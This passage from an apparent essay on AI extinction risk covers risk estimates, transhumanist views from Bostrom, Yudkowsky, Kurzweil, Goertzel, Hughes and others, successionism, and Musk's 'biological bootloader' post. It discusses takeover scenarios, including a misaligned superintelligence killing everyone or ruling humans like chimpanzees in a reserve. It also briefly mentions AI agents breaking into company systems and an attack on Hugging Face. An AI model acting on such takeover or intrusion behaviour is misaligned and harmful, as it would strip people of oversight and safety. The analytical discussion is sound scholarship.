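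Sceptics suspect the warnings are marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't fit Coxon very well, because he was quitting, and "we have no plan" is an unlikely way to promote a product. A better reason for caution is that people who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so their fear is weaker evidence than the fear of someone who used to doubt the risk. Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess with no published calculation behind it. His statement about the missing plan deserves more weight, because he knows the state of that work first-hand.

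Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that such warnings are too vague to count as risk analysis. Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by how much is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. Benthall argues that "AI" is too imprecise to be the hazard. If people fear an engineered virus, the virus is the hazard, and governments should spend more on public health whether or not AI designed the virus.

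This is good advice about viruses, but it works less well for a machine that chooses its own methods, because the machine could look for another method if one were blocked. Still, Benthall is right that a percentage is very hard to check without a mechanism, and few people who offer percentages describe the mechanism.

### AI compared with other dangers

The philosopher Toby Ord compared the main dangers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates are for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, while the other estimates here are for extinction by 2100.

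| Cause | Oxford conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

AI ranks first in every column, although it tied with nanotechnology weapons in 2008. The ranking is more stable than the estimates, which differ by a factor of 26 for AI. A partial explanation is that some people are more pessimistic about risks in general. In the tournament, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Effective altruists influenced several of these lists, so the agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent studies would be.

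Ord estimates the combined extinction risk from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars at about 0.01% per century. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk had been 1% per century, our chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a trillion. At 0.1% it would have been about 5%, and at 0.01% about 74%. This argument isn't conclusive, since only a species that survived could make it, but it makes a natural risk anywhere near 1% per century hard to believe. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, because only natural disasters have a long track record.

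AI ranks first partly because nuclear wars and most pandemics would probably leave survivors. Someone who wants to prevent the deaths of a million people, or even a billion, might reasonably put war or disease ahead of AI. The categories also overlap. If a misaligned AI killed everyone with an engineered virus, the deaths could belong in both the AI row and the pandemic row.

The public seems willing to group AI with these dangers. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People can agree with this statement without thinking AI is the greatest danger, or even a likely one.

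Calling AI the main extinction risk is therefore defensible even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. In a population of eight billion, that probability gives an expected death toll of about 30 million.

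## Why do many transhumanists put this risk first?

Around 2000, transhumanists who worried about extinction worried most about nanotechnology, and some of them wanted superintelligence quickly as a protection against it. AI moved up their list of risks later, partly because the nanotechnology they feared never arrived and partly because some of them lost confidence that anyone knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

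### Fourth on the list

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed eleven ways intelligent life from Earth might die out in a fairly sudden disaster, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were. He meant the order as a starting point for discussion rather than a firm claim. In the *Transhumanist FAQ* of 2003, he again listed the gravest dangers, but did not say that their order meant anything.

| Place | 2002 ranking | Order in the 2003 FAQ |
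|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Destructive uses of nanotechnology |
| 2 | Nuclear war | Biological warfare |
| 3 | Someone shuts down the simulation we live in | Artificial intelligence |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Nuclear war |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | Something unknown |

The nanotechnology Bostrom had in mind could build machines atom by atom. Someone might use it to make bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter, copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. He thought such robots would be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so there would probably be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Governments would also struggle to control the technology, because it needs no rare isotopes or large factories.

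The third entry in the 2002 ranking is the risk that we may be living in a simulation, which whoever runs it could switch off. Bostrom's own argument for this is that if future civilisations run enough detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost all minds like ours will be simulated. He admitted that this risk might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody refuted the argument.

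Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In the FAQ he said that anything below 20% would be unduly optimistic. Both figures are minimums and include disasters that leave people alive. He showed no calculation for either figure and gave no separate estimate for AI.

Bostrom acknowledged in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that publication bias might explain why published estimates were so alarming, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. One estimate he cited came from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century.

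### Bill Joy and the order of inventions

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He argued that some future uses of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were so dangerous that researchers should stop work in those fields. The essay attracted a lot of attention because Joy had been enthusiastic about technology. The essay was awkward for transhumanists, who shared many of his fears but still wanted the technologies.

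Bostrom summarised the main replies in the FAQ. A worldwide ban was unrealistic and would deprive people of enormous benefits. The poorest people might accept more risk in return for a better life. A ban might also increase the danger, because it would delay defences and weaken the countries that obeyed it.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky objected to Joy's statement that "we" must give up these technologies. He wrote that if humanity were united enough to do that, it could end world hunger far more easily. He suggested that anyone who thought a worldwide halt to computing progress was possible should first try to get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. Without such a halt, he argued, computers would keep improving until a government that ignored a ban, and eventually a lone hacker, could build an AI.

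Bostrom's alternative was differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, governments might support research on vaccines while delaying research on biological weapons. The policy could also involve force. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that if a country refused to regulate nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, other countries might have to attack that country as a last resort.

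Superintelligence was one of the technologies he wanted to speed up. In the FAQ he called it "especially worth promoting" because it could advise governments and help people develop defences against nanotechnology sooner. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so he thought it better to face them first. But he thought it might be better to have nanotechnology first if the safest superintelligence would be one that began as a human mind, because nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers.

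According to the FAQ, builders should also have to make a strong case, before anyone switches on a superintelligence, that doing so is safer than the alternatives. Anthropic could hardly have made that case in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

The argument for building superintelligence first depends on superintelligence removing other extinction risks. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that creating a superintelligence carries a single 20% risk of extinction, and that advanced nanotechnology carries a 1% risk each year until a superintelligence arrives and removes it. If nanotechnology comes 20 years before superintelligence, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.99²⁰, or about 65%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80%.

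But getting superintelligence first may mean hurrying, and people who hurry make more mistakes. If haste raised the risk from superintelligence above about 35%, humanity would be safer taking its time and living with nanotechnology for 20 years. Yudkowsky first thought haste would make people safer, but later believed the opposite.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky grew up with a strong faith in technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he names Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine, as a major influence. Pournelle was replying to people who predicted famine and exhausted resources, and to those who feared nuclear power. At 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in *Sites*, a post to the Extropians' email list. He wrote that the essay included the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

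In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested planning space stations where a few people could survive a war. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and thought nanotechnology had at least a 70% chance of causing human extinction.

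The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins and aimed to speed up the development of AI. By June 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, he accepted that a superintelligence could itself cause extinction, and he cited the risk's place on Bostrom's list. He still wanted to build one soon. He expected making an AI friendly to take no more than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the work.

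He also thought delay would make things worse. Faster computers would make AI easier to build, but would not make it easier to build a friendly one. Eventually people who knew nothing about safety could build AI, perhaps even by accident. He warned that people who refuse to accept any risk may end up taking a larger one. They might reject an option with a 20% risk of disaster because another offered a supposed 5% chance of no risk, even though it also carried a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The overall risk of the option they chose would be 85.5%.

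Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that he changed his mind in late 2002. He worked out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done, and concluded that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed everyone, including him. He had never written the code and thought it would be vain to say that he had nearly destroyed the world, but he had intended to build such a machine.

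He had long known that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but he had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to create a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be too clever to go wrong. Even after he began writing about friendly AI, failure did not seem real to him, just as death may not seem real to a teenager who skips the seat belt. In late 2002, he wrote, "my childhood technophilia finally broke". He decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

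Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments below Yudkowsky's essay. He expected that working out how to make AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and its work would make no difference. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness can't be added to an AI as a separate part, because the whole system has to do the right thing. He also suspected that many AGI researchers were more afraid of a rival beating them than of killing everyone.

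Legg was right that the most cautious group would not build the most capable systems. But every competitor can justify hurrying with the same argument, that someone less careful will otherwise build AGI first.

The Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and began to focus on the risks of AI. In December 2012 it sold its name and the conference it had run since 2006, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In January 2024, MIRI announced that it was prioritizing policy and public communication. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better.

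MIRI now wants something close to Joy's proposal, which Yudkowsky had called impossible. The main argument for hurrying was that a friendly superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, but that doesn't persuade anyone who expects the first superintelligence to be unfriendly.

A halt may also be easier to enforce than it seemed in 2001. Bostrom noted in the FAQ that governments' ability to enforce a ban may change over time. Yudkowsky's lone hacker could not build the most capable models of 2026, because training them takes enormous data centres, which are also hard to hide. A halt would become harder to enforce if better software let people train similar models with far fewer chips.

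### Why nanotechnology lost first place

In the 2008 Oxford survey, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied as the most likely causes of extinction. Toby Ord's table of risk estimates, published in 2020, did not list nanotechnology separately.

The simplest explanation is that AI has improved enormously, while nobody has built the self-copying robots Bostrom feared. Many people also doubt that such robots are possible. A commenter in the online discussion *For FAI* compared making them to building with Lego by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. The commenter thought such nanotechnology was less likely than human-level AI, and that including it weakened arguments about AI, because a scenario that requires both is less likely than one that requires only AI.

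Fears about AI also came to include nanotechnology. In the scenario Yudkowsky published in 2008, a superintelligence uses it to act on the world without human help. Someone who expects superintelligence soon has less reason to worry about nanotechnology separately, because a superintelligence would probably be the first to develop it.

In 2002 Bostrom thought engineers could prevent accidents with self-copying robots by making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or by designing them so that any copying error would almost certainly stop them working. He worried more about someone deliberately using them to kill everyone. A superintelligence, however, could kill everyone because of a mistake by its builders, without anyone intending it, and nobody has found a comparably simple safeguard.

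The failed forecasts about nanotechnology are a reason to be cautious about forecasts of extinction from AI, particularly Yudkowsky's. Humanity's survival alone would be only weak evidence against his 70% estimate, since a 70% risk leaves a 30% chance of survival. But the technology he feared also did not appear in the period he named. Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that AI is obviously arriving. That is a good answer to people who doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that one would kill everyone.

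### Do their reasons put AI first?

Transhumanists needed less persuading of this risk than most people because they already believed that someone could build a superintelligence. Bostrom reported in 2003 that many of them expected one before 2050. Common estimates of the human brain's processing power ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions per second, and the fastest computer under construction, due from IBM in 2005, would perform about 2 × 10¹⁴. If speeds doubled every 18 months, the fastest computers would reach the highest estimate around 2018. Bostrom thought it was harder to predict when the software would be ready.

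People who believed this had reason to think early about the machine's goals, but the belief gave them no reason to expect those goals to be bad. Enthusiasts for a technology may also expect it too soon. By 2026 the belief no longer distinguished transhumanists from other people, since large companies were openly trying to build such machines.

Another reason is that making AI safe would help with other risks. Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI working on nanotechnology to develop defences eagerly and refuse to develop weapons. An unfriendly AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. This is a good argument for working on AI safety before other dangers, but it does not show that AI is more likely than an engineered disease to kill everyone. It also depends on the friendly AI serving everyone, and Bostrom worried that the first superintelligence might serve only its makers.

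Extinction would also destroy the posthuman future that transhumanists hope for, in which enormous numbers of people might live much longer and better lives. Giving up technology forever would be an existential disaster too by Bostrom's definition, so someone can be terrified of superintelligence and still want people to build one eventually.

However, the loss of that future makes every extinction risk worse. It is a reason to rank AI above nuclear war only if AI is more likely to leave no survivors, or to stop the survivors from ever recovering. A transhumanist might also ask why a superintelligence that replaced us would not count as a posthuman success. In the FAQ, Bostrom answered that people are not disposable, and that it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily to replace them with "better" ones. Even someone who disagreed with him might see little value in a future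 where the superintelligence only made paperclips.

Many transhumanists also do not expect an intelligent machine to be kind just because it is intelligent. They see human nature as a product of evolution that technology could change, so they have less reason to expect every intelligent mind to resemble ours. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is an evolved trait, and that stories about robot rebellions come from imagining machines with human instincts. A machine without those instincts would not rebel out of pride or resentment, but since compassion also evolved, the machine would lack that too unless its makers managed to build it in. After 2002 he put more emphasis on how hard that would be, and on how few of the AI designs people might try would be friendly.

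This reason is weaker for language models, which pick up some human attitudes from their training text. But they do not reliably act on them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

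## Do most transhumanists agree?

Most transhumanists probably did not agree, at least between 2004 and 2013, when several groups polled them or people with similar interests. Those who ranked superintelligence as the greatest danger seem to have been a prominent minority. The evidence is weak because none of the pollsters asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction.

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The sociologist James Hughes, who helped to run the association, reports in *H+ and Religion* (2007) that more than 1,100 members answered the first two surveys. The association ran those two partly to find ten statements people could use to test whether they were transhumanists. In the 2007 survey, almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change" by 2040. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists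 as Nihilists*, took this to mean that many members were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm.

But "cataclysmic" need not mean extinction, or even harm, so someone who expected medicine to abolish ageing within ten years could reasonably have agreed with the statement. In 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank founded by Hughes and Bostrom, asked its audience about nearly the same statement, with 2050 as the date. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports that 52% of those who supported singularitarianism agreed, compared with 31% of the other respondents. Most singularitarians look forward to the singularity, so many of them probably didn't mean a disaster. Hughes adds that some expect disaster from every singularity except the kind they prefer.

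About a third of the transhumanists in the IEET survey were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, though Hughes doesn't say how many people responded. Someone can be indifferent to singularitarianism and still worry about the danger, and every group in the survey wanted the IEET to give more priority to reducing global catastrophic risks.

The lowest figure for extinction comes from a poll that the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, paid for in July 2012. Pellissier (2012) reports in *Transhumanists* that 818 people answered. For the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% predicted accelerating progress and then a singularity, while 3.7%, or about 30 people, predicted extinction. The shares add up to roughly 100%, so each person seems to have chosen one prediction. Someone who gave extinction a 40% chance and a singularity 50% would have chosen the singularity. The 3.7% is therefore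 the share of people who thought extinction was the most likely future, and it can't be compared with the 5% median probability in the AI Impacts survey of researchers.

Pellissier found respondents mainly through the social media accounts of a few well-known transhumanists. About 90% of them were men, and almost half were in their twenties. One editor refused to advertise the poll because of doubts about its privacy and methods.

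The most relevant question came from LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. In 2011 it asked readers which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Of 1,090 respondents, 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic and 16.5% chose unfriendly AI, a difference of about 14 people. A year later, 23% chose an engineered pandemic, 14.5% chose environmental collapse and 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, which had dropped behind environmental collapse. Respondents who worked with computers answered much like everyone else.

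These readers were generally familiar with the argument. In 2011, 38.5% of them had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's main series of essays. But the question had a deadline, so a reader who expected superintelligence in 2150 had no reason to choose AI, however dangerous it seemed. The question also counted disasters that killed 90% of humanity, which would have left about 700 million people alive in 2011. This too favours pandemics over AI.

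LessWrong readers may also not be representative of transhumanists. According to *2022 Survey Results*, only one of that year's 186 respondents named transhumanism as another community they belonged to. Respondents had to write it in, so the true number was probably higher. Transhumanists also vary a good deal. About 81% of the Terasem respondents weren't religious, but the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported that 77% of its 120 members belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

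No survey since 2013 appears to have asked self-described transhumanists about this risk, so nobody knows their views after the events of 2026. Their leading writers have explained why they disagree.

### Kurzweil: we will merge with it

Ray Kurzweil, who became the best-known transhumanist through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expects people to merge with AI instead of competing with it. In the book, he predicted that tiny devices in the bloodstream would connect human brains to computers, and he dated the singularity to 2045. He thinks there will be no division between humans and machines of the kind the extinction argument assumes, because AI grows out of human society, billions of people use it, and it will gradually become part of them.

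He didn't think this made AI safe. He wrote in the same book that no purely technical defence against a hostile superintelligence would work, since a greater intelligence could find a way around anything a lesser one designed. He hoped that machines developed within an open and tolerant society would adopt that society's values.

Others have since adopted the idea of merging as protection. In a Dubai speech quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *Bread and Relevance*, Elon Musk predicted a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence and called for a high-bandwidth connection to the brain. According to Torres (2026) in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, OpenAI head Sam Altman has argued that merging is the only way "we" will survive superintelligence.

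One problem is that superintelligence could arrive before brain enhancement does, and people would then have to survive it with the brains they have now. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into companies' computers, while brain implants were still mainly medical devices for people with conditions such as paralysis.

Merging with computers may not solve the problem even if it comes in time. Suppose your brain and an attached computer start out doing equal amounts of thinking, and the computer's amount doubles every year while your brain's stays the same. After ten years your brain does about one part in 1,025 of the thinking. What you do then depends mostly on the computer's goals. If those goals were misaligned, you might not notice the change, because the computer would be doing most of your thinking. Somebody therefore still has to get the computer's goals right.

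Kurzweil's point about society is stronger than his point about implants, because language models have learned some human attitudes, much as he hoped, though they don't reliably act on them.

### Goertzel: the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, had been director of research at the Singularity Institute. In October 2010 he published a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, rejecting the idea that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race.

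Goertzel complained that he couldn't find a full argument for this, so he pieced together a four-claim version from conversations and essays.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into something terrible.
3. Once an AGI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself too fast for people to stop it.
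4. If it does, it will probably not respect people's right to exist unless its makers proved beforehand that it would.

He thought the first claim was true but irrelevant, because people will design an AGI, teach it and live alongside it rather than pick a mind at random. He doubted the second because human values have changed enormously over the centuries without becoming worthless. He considered a very sudden takeoff possible but unlikely in the early stages, when people would still have time to learn from the machines. Without the first three claims, he saw little reason to accept the fourth.

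He also thought that a proof of safety might be impossible, and that theory alone would teach people little about machine ethics. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, and study how they behaved before building anything more powerful.

The complaint that the argument was missing was fair in 2010. Bostrom, Carlsmith and others have since written it out at length, which makes it easier to see where Goertzel's objections apply. His first objection still holds and resembles David Thorstad's about counting possible goals. His second is weaker than it looks, because human values changed in people who kept human bodies, needed one another and died after a few decades, and a superintelligence would have none of those limits.

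Developers have more or less followed Goertzel's advice to build systems and study them. The results have been useful, but companies kept releasing more capable models before they understood the faults in the previous ones, which supports part of the institute's case. Goertzel's plan works only if developers slow down when an experiment goes badly.

Someone could accept everything Goertzel wrote and still think AI is the greatest extinction risk. He was attacking the claim that disaster is *highly likely*. A 5% chance of extinction from AI would not count as the Scary Idea, but it would still be higher than most estimates of the chance of extinction from nuclear war.

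### Hughes: politics, not prophecy

James Hughes objects more to how singularitarians imagine history than to their claims about technology. He accepts that rapid progress in AI, robotics and uploading is plausible, and he thinks people should prepare for the dangers. But he suspects that singularitarians overestimate the chance of a sudden takeoff because their beliefs resemble those of religious groups awaiting the end of the world. Someone who expects a godlike AI to save or kill everyone soon would see little point in arguing about political questions such as taxes.

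Hughes expects an accumulation of smaller changes, which democratic governments would have a better chance of controlling. He calls this position technoprogressivism. He wants technoprogressives to work now on cybercrime, cyberwarfare and the regulation of dangerous technologies, rather than wait for a friendly AI to protect people from hostile ones. He points out that software doesn't need to be intelligent to be dangerous. He also wants them to argue for a basic income before machines take most people's jobs, because he doubts that abundance will be shared automatically.

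His audience didn't divide neatly along these lines. About 40% of the technoprogressives were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism, but 58% of the radical leftists supported it, compared with 45% of everyone else. Hughes guesses that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order appeals to people who once hoped for a revolution.

The resemblance to religion isn't evidence for or against a fast takeoff. People also predicted the end of the world before anyone built nuclear weapons, and their failed predictions had no bearing on whether the weapons would work. Research bottlenecks support Hughes against an explosion that takes days, but they are weaker evidence against a few years of very fast progress. Democratic governments are slow; the European Union, for example, took about three years to pass its AI Act after the European Commission proposed it. Gradual change isn't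 necessarily safe either, as Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Hughes acknowledged the drawbacks of his own approach. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, given that similar efforts against other weapons of mass destruction had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also noted that an off switch for the internet might stop a dangerous AI but would help governments that want to silence their citizens.

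Hughes's opponents have since moved closer to his view that political action is needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now wants an international agreement, which is the sort of collective action Hughes had in mind, though he didn't ask for a halt.

### More and Fuller: is caution un-transhumanist?

Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 in response to the precautionary principle. The strict form of the precautionary principle forbids a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. More thought this would have blocked most of the inventions people now depend on. Under his principle, the freedom to innovate is valuable, and anyone who wants to restrict it should judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep restrictions in proportion to the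 probability and size of the harm.

More's principle doesn't automatically favour building superintelligence quickly. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the rule would save eight million lives on average, at $12,500 each. Governments in rich countries routinely pay hundreds of times as much per life for safer roads and cleaner air, so the rule looks proportionate. More could reply that nobody has scientific grounds for the tenth of a percentage point, and that the calculation leaves out everyone who would die while the rule delayed a cure. The disagreement is then about the evidence and the harm from delay, and transhumanist values don't settle it.

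The principle works poorly if humanity gets only one try with superintelligence, because by the time there is scientific evidence of harm, it might be too late.

The sociologist Steve Fuller went further than More, calling Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" in an essay for the IEET. Fuller objects that Bostrom sees risk only as a threat and tries to prevent the worst outcomes instead of asking what a radical change might make possible. Fuller prefers the example of Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who thought in detail about life after a nuclear war. Fuller thinks preparing for disaster produced inventions that were useful even though the disaster never came. His example is the internet, which the American military supported partly to keep scientists in contact after an attack.

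Fuller thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. He is probably right about most dangers. But Kahn's approach depends on survivors who can recover, and an existential disaster leaves none. Fuller comes close to admitting this at the end of his essay, when he concedes that people who don't survive the transition might not share his view of it.

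Fuller's better question is where the cyborgs are in Bostrom's paperclip story, which treats humans and the machine as separate. Fuller thinks the two will blend, and that a human mind need not stay in the body of *Homo sapiens*. This is a version of Kurzweil's argument and has the same problem with timing.

Fuller's word "precautionary" is also an odd description of Bostrom in 2003, when he wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence. By 2026 he put even more emphasis on how delay would harm people alive today.

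### Would it be so bad if machines replaced us?

Some people who expect machines to displace humanity don't regard this as a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic version of this view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, built from our knowledge instead of our genes. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time, then fade away like elderly parents while their children made their own lives. Moravec also described how a surgeon might transfer a human mind into a machine piece by piece, so some people could join their descendants.

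Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has defended a similar view in recent years. He argues that humanity has no single government that could stop AI, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with most of the resources and power. He concludes that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and might even be proud of it.

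Yudkowsky could accept nearly every step of that argument. He and Sutton mainly disagree about whether the result would be good, which the argument doesn't establish, since an event can be both inevitable and terrible. Parents who accept that their children will outlive them don't usually accept being killed by them. Even someone who welcomed worthy successors would need their makers to specify their goals well, because a paperclip maximiser would not be a worthy successor.

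Torres distinguishes this view, which journalists now call AI successionism, from the hope of becoming posthuman oneself through enhancement or uploading. Under successionism, new machines displace us as an invasive species might displace the animals on an island. The *Transhumanist FAQ* clearly supports becoming posthuman oneself. Bostrom wrote there that the aim is to give people alive now and those born later the option of becoming posthuman, not to replace them with a new breed.

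If becoming posthuman is optional, some people may decline, so humans and posthumans would have to live together. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it implausible, since ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Transhumanists have had doubts too. Reynolds reports that in the association's 2007 survey, only 46% agreed that humans and posthumans could share one society and polity, though some of the others may have been unsure.

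### Musk's bootloader

On October 5, 2026, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system and is not needed after that. Musk had used the image as a warning in a 2014 post, quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, in which he hoped that we are "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence.

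People disagreed about what Musk meant by the new post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood it in much the same way, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning but was still expressing concern about AI safety.

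The post doesn't mention what happens to people after the superintelligence leaves for the stars. Musk gave more detail in an interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that aired on October 20. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports him as saying that AI still threatens human survival and that people can't expect to stay in control of machines a million times cleverer than they are. He expected such machines to treat us roughly as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule us.

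As a safeguard, Musk proposed building AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe. He argued that a curious machine would find human civilisation interesting and want to preserve it. He also warned against training a model to believe contradictory things, citing HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it decides that delivering them dead would satisfy both orders.

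So Musk probably wasn't calling for human extinction. He seems to expect people to survive, but it would still be a takeover because they wouldn't be in charge, just as chimpanzees in a reserve have no say in its size.

A machine's curiosity about people probably wouldn't protect us either, unless it also cared about us. Curious people have kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades. A machine with the goal of understanding human evolution might learn more from experimenting on us than from leaving us alone, or it might need only a few thousand specimens and a good set of recordings.

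### Gebru and Torres: one ideology, two moods

The sharpest outside critics reject transhumanists' hopes for artificial general intelligence as well as their fears about it. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that both come from one family of ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a belief in spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future).

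Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who coined "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the people who promised utopia through AGI, and warned that it might kill everyone, also supplied much of the money and enthusiasm for building it. Meanwhile, they say, companies exploit workers, concentrate power and release systems that discriminate against people. They argue that talk of extinction makes the companies' products seem powerful and distracts from harms that are already happening.

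Much of the history is accurate. The Singularity Institute was founded to hasten AI, and many of those who fear a bad superintelligence still want a good one. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a leading figure among the rationalists, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on the danger. In his letter, which Torres quotes, Alexander rejects a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI because it would consign humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Someone who shares Alexander's fears but doesn't want even a good superintelligence could support the ban.

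But where an argument comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Julian Huxley's beliefs about heredity have no bearing on whether a machine with the wrong goals could kill everyone. In 1951, before Huxley had coined the word "transhumanism", Alan Turing already expected machines to take control at some point, and many of the AI researchers who now worry about extinction have no evident attachment to transhumanism.

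Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionist" even to Yudkowsky, who has spent years trying to stop people from building a machine that he thinks would kill everyone. The label makes sense only if extinction includes a future in which *Homo sapiens* disappears because people have chosen to become something else. Many people would dislike that future, and Torres may be right that it would leave no room for those who refused, but it is very different from one in which everyone dies against their will.

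Separately from the question of ancestry, Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can properly test a machine meant for all purposes, because nobody can list everything it might do. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres concluded that companies should build systems with limited, well-defined tasks. Many people who fear superintelligence recommend something similar, although the two think such fears are a distraction.

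People from these movements share a background, so their agreement in ranking AI first is weaker evidence that they are right. The same is true of agreement among transhumanists who rank it low because they learned from Kurzweil that the future would be wonderful.

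## What do the scenarios of abundance promise, and what do they assume?

Hopeful writers expect superintelligence to end most disease, ageing and poverty, and they mostly assume that its makers have already got its goals right. The best-known scenarios differ in which technology brings these benefits and how soon it arrives.

### The main scenarios

The *Transhumanist FAQ* of 2003 relied on nanotechnology more than on AI. Its central device is the assembler, a microscopic machine with computer-controlled arms that would build objects molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler described it in 1986. Because assemblers could also copy themselves, as trees and potato plants do, Bostrom expected their products to cost about as little as firewood or potatoes. Automated factories might double in number within hours. Other tiny machines would repair ageing cells, or scan a brain in enough detail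 to upload it. An upload would not age, could keep backups of itself, and would need no physical food or housing.

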